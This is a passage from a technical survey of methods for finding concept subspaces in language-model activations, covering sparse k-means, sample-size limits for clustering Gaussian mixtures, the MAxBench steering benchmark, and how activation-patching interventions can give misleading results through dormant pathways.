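where Bⱼ is the part of coordinate j's variance that lies between the clusters. The squared weights may add up to at most 1, and the weights themselves to at most a limit chosen by the user. A low limit forces most weights to zero. The algorithm starts with equal weights, runs k-means, raises the weights of coordinates that separate the clusters, and repeats.

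Sparse k-means starts with a round of ordinary k-means, so it can inherit that round's mistakes. If 50 coordinates have a variance of 25, the first clusters will probably follow some of them, and those coordinates then receive most of the weight. Standardising the coordinates prevents this if the high-variance directions are individual coordinates, but not if they are combinations of several coordinates.

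Setting the limit on the weights for too few relevant coordinates can also produce a meaningless cluster boundary, however much data there is. In the 16-coordinate example, after standardising, the correct grouping scores about 0.81 with equal weights on all the relevant coordinates, while splitting the data in half along a single irrelevant coordinate scores 0.64. If the limit allows equal weights on only eight coordinates, the correct grouping scores 0.62, which is lower than the irrelevant split.

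Löffler and colleagues wrote in 2020 that such weighted and penalised versions of k-means work well in practice but lacked a sound theoretical treatment. Learning a rotated subspace for the clusters does not necessarily give better results. Plant and colleagues report that Sub-K-Means, which searches for a k-means clustering and the best linear subspace for it at the same time, did not improve the clustering of the traffic-sign photographs on which k-means scored 0.28.

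### More groups than dimensions

The thresholds change again when there are more groups than dimensions, as in the largest MFAs, with 32,000 regions. The group centres can then add the same variance in every direction, so the covariance matrix doesn't reveal them. For example, four groups in a plane centred at (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3) are easy to see, but the variance is the same in every direction. *Low-degree Lower bounds for clustering in moderate dimension* (2026) builds a high-dimensional version in which the covariance contains no information about the groups, so an algorithm has to use higher moments, as with whitened data.

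In *The low-degree sample complexity of clustering Gaussian mixtures*, Carpentier and Verzelen (2026) study how many samples are needed to cluster K groups with randomly placed centres and equal noise. Their results cover low-degree polynomials, a class of computations that matches the best known efficient algorithms on many problems. With fewer than K² samples, these computations do essentially no better than clustering by distance, which needs a squared separation of about √d.

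For 32,768 groups, K² is about 1.1 billion, so 100 million activations are too few. In 4,096 dimensions, the centres would have to be about 8 standard deviations apart, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. Recovering groups much closer together would take around 3 × 10¹⁴ activations. Carpentier and Verzelen add that a standard version of the conjecture linking low-degree polynomials to all efficient algorithms was recently disproved, so there is strong evidence for these limits but no proof.

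Concepts are much easier to find when activations are sums of them. The 20 independent concepts considered earlier have over a million combinations. But if their directions are perpendicular, and each concept is present half the time and shifts activations by 4 units, then each adds a variance of 4 along its direction. PCA can then begin to find the 20-dimensional subspace with a few hundred activations, and ICA can look for the separate directions within it.

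### Planting a direction in real activations

Nearly all these thresholds assume that the noise is normal and independent across directions, and most also assume that its variance is the same in every direction. A more direct test for a particular model is to add a known vector to a random share of its real activations, then check whether a method recovers the vector and identifies which activations were altered. Repeating this with different vector lengths and shares would give an empirical threshold, with the model's own unequal variances and other concepts serving as the noise. The planted-manifold test in *Structuring Sparsity* used entirely synthetic activations, so it did not include this noise.

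How weak a concept can be before clustering misses it would depend on the direction of the planted vector. If a few directions hold most of the variance, a random vector lies mostly outside them, where there is less competing variation. A real concept may share directions with related concepts and be harder to find. A more realistic test would plant vectors along known concept directions, in activations where those concepts are absent.

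## Whether recovered subspaces match known concepts and affect the model

When researchers plant a vector, they have a known answer to compare with. For a concept that a network has learned by itself, nobody knows the true subspace, so the tests are indirect. Researchers can check whether position in the subspace matches human labels, whether changing that position changes the output as expected, and whether the subspace covers all the values of the concept. A subspace can pass one test and fail another. For example, a subspace that separates only weekdays from weekends matches those labels but does not distinguish Monday from Tuesday, and later layers may not use it.

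### Sampling from a recovered concept

MAxBench, the benchmark by Appapogu and colleagues, uses intervention to test how much of a concept a recovered subspace covers. It inserts random points from the subspace into the model and records which values of the concept appear in the generated text. *Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces* (2026) takes the same approach and reports more varied output than steering along one direction produces.

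The six concepts are animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days of the week and years. For each value, such as "lion" or "Egypt", GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences ending in that word, for example "The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is Egypt". Appapogu and colleagues removed that word and recorded the activation just before it, at one layer in each of four models. They made ten versions of the data, each with some values missing, to test whether a method could recover a concept from incomplete examples.

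They compared ten methods. Difference in means and ReFT-r1 each find a single direction from examples with and without the concept. Five methods fit an affine subspace to the concept's own activations, centred at their mean: PCA, factor analysis, a linear probe, a low-rank version of the probe, and a method based on differences between the average activations of the concept's values. An MFA and an SAE learn from general text. The tenth method draws a smooth curve through the average activations of ordered values, and they applied it only to the days.

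A point sampled from an affine subspace is

s = Lq + b

where b is the centre, the columns of L are perpendicular directions, and q holds random normal values. The intervention moves the model's activation part of the way to s, as Shafran and colleagues did with centroids. For the single directions and the SAE features, b is zero. With 30 points and five prompts, each test produces 150 outputs.

A language model rates each output from 0 to 2 for whether it mentions the concept, for fluency, and for whether it follows the instruction. The concept rating serves as the measure of exclusivity, meaning that the subspace contains the concept and nothing else. For completeness, Appapogu and colleagues compute a diversity score from the normalised entropy

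D = −Σ p log p / log Z

where p is one value's share of all the mentions and Z is the number of possible values. If a concept has categories, such as mammals and birds, they add a second entropy for the categories. For days and years they double the first. The final score is the harmonic mean of the four scores, with a maximum of 2.

Suppose samples from a days-of-the-week subspace produce only Monday and Tuesday, equally often, in otherwise perfect text. The normalised entropy is log 2 / log 7 = 0.36, so the diversity score is 0.71 and the final score is 1.38. A subspace can therefore score near 1.4 even when its samples omit five of the seven days.

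Exclusivity is harder to measure this way, because an output that mentions an animal gets the full concept score even if the intervention also changed the tone or tense, as long as the text stays fluent and on topic.

| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five affine subspaces fitted to concept data | 1.54–1.59 | 1.35–1.45 | 1.17–1.23 | 1.22–1.26 |
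| MFA, one selected region | 1.40 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| SAE, selected features | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Difference in means, one direction | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction | 0.68 | 1.02 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Random directions around the concept mean | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.61 |

These are averages over the concepts, using the best number of dimensions for each concept and method. The five affine methods score about the same in every model, although PCA and factor analysis use no labels for the individual values. Unsupervised methods seem to describe a concept's subspace as well as supervised ones once someone has collected activations for the concept, but collecting them requires knowing the concept.

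### Location and direction

An affine subspace has a location and a set of directions. To separate their contributions, Appapogu and colleagues moved each subspace to the origin while keeping its directions, and scores fell in all four models. They also kept the concept mean and sampled around it in random directions. On Gemma-3-1B this scored 1.39, practically the same as the MFA, so most of the benefit in that model comes from location. Increasing the number of dimensions from 1 to 16 made little difference, so the benchmark gives little information about how many dimensions a concept needs.

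On the other three models, random directions scored between 0.31 and 0.63. Appapogu and colleagues take this as a sign that the fitted directions matter there. The baseline may also have failed simply because it added too much noise, since fluency fell to 0.64 on Llama and 0.27 on Qwen, compared with 1.80 on Gemma-3-1B. The researchers tried ten standard deviations for the samples, the smallest equal to the length of the shortest activation they recorded. With that standard deviation in each of 16 directions, the random part of a sample is about four times as long as the shortest activation, and in all 4,096 directions it is 64 times as long. If the random baseline used the same settings, noise this large could have obscured the concept mean. A fairer baseline would use a random subspace with the same number of dimensions and the same spread as the fitted one.

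Sampling around the origin also contributes to the low benchmark scores of single directions. The random value q is negative half the time, so half the samples from a difference-in-means direction point away from the concept. SAE features have the same problem because their strengths in the SAE are never negative.

### What the MFA and SAE scores depend on

The MFA beats the SAE on Gemma-3-1B and Qwen but loses on the other two models. The MFA's results on the days of the week show how unstable it can be.

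| Method, days only | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five affine subspaces | 1.77–1.81 | 1.76–1.84 | 1.75–1.81 | 1.70–1.72 |
| MFA | 1.34 | 1.51 | 0.32 | 1.55 |
| SAE | 0.61 | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
| Prompting | 0.86 | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

The MFA scores vary little with which days are missing from the data, so the choice of missing days does not explain the problem on Llama. One possible cause is that the benchmark uses a single region for each concept. An MFA could divide the days among several regions, or group these sentences by their last remaining word rather than by the day that comes next. In either case, no single region would cover the concept, although several together might.

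Labels also play a part in these two methods. After training an MFA with 9,000 regions on general text, Appapogu and colleagues compute each region's average responsibility for sentences about the concept, subtract its average for other sentences, and keep the region with the largest difference. For the SAE they rank features by the Matthews correlation coefficient,

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

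where T and F stand for true and false, and P and N for positives and negatives. A feature that is active on 90 of 100 sentences about animals and 10 of 100 others scores 0.8. The results therefore show whether a useful region or set of features exists somewhere in the trained model. A researcher without labels would still have to find it and recognise what it represents.

All the methods could produce values that were missing from the data. On Gemma-3-1B, the MFA produced 65 mentions of countries outside the benchmark's list of 30, compared with 26 to 36 for the affine methods. On Llama, the MFA produced only 4, compared with 11 to 21 for the affine methods. The missing values are not necessarily unusual, since the list of animals includes axolotls and geckos but not dogs or cats.

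The curve through the average activations scored 1.93 for the days on Gemma-3-27B, higher than even prompting. On Llama it scored 1.71, lower than every affine subspace, so following the shape of the concept does not always help.

The prompts name the topic and give three sample answers. Prompting beat every other method on average in the three larger models, while Gemma-3-1B often failed to mention the topic it was told to discuss. A subspace can describe activations correctly and still steer text less well than a prompt, because these are different tasks and because the intervention changes only one layer, whereas a prompt can affect every layer.

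A control with unrelated nouns, such as "bread" and "chair", casts more doubt on the benchmark as a test of concepts. Appapogu and colleagues expected these nouns to score lower than real concepts, as they did on Gemma-3-1B and Llama. But on Gemma-3-27B, and for some methods on Qwen, some real concepts scored below the unrelated nouns. Sampling can evidently bring out a set of words even if nothing connects them, so a good score alone is not evidence that the model treats the set as one concept.

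### Structure the network does not use

Activations can contain structure from the input that the network never uses. If the inputs to a layer lie on a curve and the layer only rotates them, a clustering method would cut the curve into segments both before and after the layer. The segments might match human labels well, but they would describe the data, not anything the network had learned. A layer with random weights can also preserve groups that are far apart in its input, so running the same clustering on an untrained copy of the network is a useful control.

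Even when the network does use the structure, clustering may divide it in the wrong way. Let one coordinate be 1 for red and −1 for blue, and another be 1 for a square and −1 for a circle. The activations form four clusters. One network might read colour and shape separately in its next layer. Another might compute

max(0, colour + shape − 1)

which is 1 for a red square and 0 for the other three combinations. The activations are identical in both networks, so no method that sees only these activations can tell whether the network works with "red" and "square" or with "red square". This applies to SSC, MFAs and NDM alike.

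The usual way to test whether a recovered subspace affects the model is to intervene on it. If removing the subspace has no effect on any output, the network probably does not need it for those outputs. Intervention is less useful for identifying the exact subspace. Suppose two inputs differ only along the true concept direction, and later layers depend only on that direction. Patching along a different direction, with a cosine of 0.9 to the true one, still produces 0.9² = 81 percent of the effect. It can also be unclear what the output should be after the intervention, particularly for a concept nobody has named.

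A second reply is that a division can be useful even if the network divides things differently. For example, someone who knows the effects of the "red square" and "red circle" clusters can work out much of the effect of red. This reply is reasonable if the aim is to learn what information is present, but less so if the aim is to describe the computation step by step. To describe the computation, a method needs information from later layers, such as the effects on predictions that Chormai and colleagues use.

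### Effects through unused pathways

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that interventions can also be misleading, because patching a subspace can change the output through a pathway the model does not normally use.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later layer uses it, so its direction is disconnected. The second is 0 on every normal input, but changing it would affect a later layer, so its direction is dormant. Copying either coordinate from an input with the concept to one without it does not change the output.

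Now patch along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2. The activation with the concept is (1, 0), and its projection onto v is 0.71. The activation without it is (−1, 0), and its projection is −0.71. Patching adds the difference, 1.41, along v:

(−1, 0) + 1.41v = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The second coordinate is now 1 and the output changes, so the diagonal seems to carry the concept.

Disconnected directions are common among the neurons of an MLP block. These neurons affect the rest of the model only through a matrix that maps them to the residual stream. If there are four times as many neurons as residual coordinates, the matrix maps at least three quarters of the dimensions to zero. Makelov and colleagues applied DAS, which learns a subspace by its effect on the output, to sentences like the one about Mary and John. DAS found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of the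 names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task.

Researchers have found a similar effect for stored facts. Patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a small edit of the model's weights, which may explain why editing a layer can change a fact that isn't stored there.

Their results do not rule out subspace patching in general. In the residual stream, DAS found a direction for the same position information, and further tests of the mechanism supported it. They therefore consider the residual stream a safer place to patch.

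Patching along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, gives (0, −1) and the opposite effect, so another possible interpretation is that both diagonals carry the concept and normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, because such cancelling pairs would have to exist in every MLP layer between two components that communicate. Tanyel and Ayvaz note in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) that Wu and colleagues dispute the dormant-pathway interpretation.

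Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a test that does not depend on settling this dispute, which is to compare every learned effect with the effect of patching the whole activation. Let Δ be the difference between the two activations and w the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. Patching along a direction d of length 1 changes the output by approximately

(w · d)(d · Δ).

The effects for a complete set of perpendicular directions add up to w · Δ, the approximate effect of patching the whole activation. In the example, the two diagonals have effects of 1 and −1, and patching the whole activation has no effect. A part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining directions have a combined effect of the opposite sign.

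Patching one direction can easily have a larger effect than patching the whole activation. If θ is the angle between w and Δ, the largest possible effect of one direction is (1 + cos θ)/(2 cos θ) times the effect of the whole, or three times when cos θ is 0.2. On CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, the median DAS score is two to three times the score for patching the whole activation. The usual DAS training always rewards a larger effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz instead retrained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input, and most of the excess disappeared. They tested the residual stream, so patching there is not enough to prevent inflated effects.

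Clustering methods are partly protected against inflated effects because their training ignores the model's output. The problem can return if researchers then select directions by how much those directions change the answer, which may happen when fitting a mask for the RAVEL and multiple-choice tests.

Huang and Hahn give three reasons to trust patching on the subspaces found by NDM. The best is that NDM looks for subspaces that share little information. In the example, position along one diagonal exactly determines position along the other, so NDM would favor the original coordinates. The argument is weaker for a concept that is either present or absent, because NDM can leave such a concept split between two blocks.

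They also point out that they patch only the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend, but the DAS results show that this is not sufficient. They inspected the subspaces by reading examples, which supports many of the blocks but not the unclear one at layer 8 that had the largest effect for the subject's position.

Their experiment on stored and contextual knowledge compares patching one block with patching the whole activation, as Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend. Both made Qwen copy from the context 100 percent of the time. Because the score cannot go higher, the comparison cannot show whether the block's effect was inflated.

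### Concepts with little variance

Most of these tests use prominent concepts. In MAxBench, the model is about to produce a word for the concept, and the right word is among its five most likely next tokens at least two thirds of the time. The affine methods are also fitted only to activations for that concept, so they do not have to find it among others. The small MFAs in the RAVEL and multiple-choice tests had a similar advantage because they were trained on the tasks' own prompts. In the planted-manifold test, all concepts have the same average size.

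The GPT-2 circuit tests come closest to testing weaker concepts. One version of the score divides a block's effect by its variance, so a block with little variance can score well if patching it changes the output. But a block's variance may be a poor measure of the strength of any one concept in it. None of these benchmarks varies a concept's strength while keeping everything else the same, so they cannot show how weak a concept can be before a method misses it.

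Dividing by variance also makes a weak concept that the model relies on hard to distinguish from a dormant direction, because both have large effects relative to their variance. To tell them apart, a researcher has to check whether the small variation along the direction follows the concept on ordinary text. If it does not, a large patching effect is not evidence that the model uses that direction to represent the concept.
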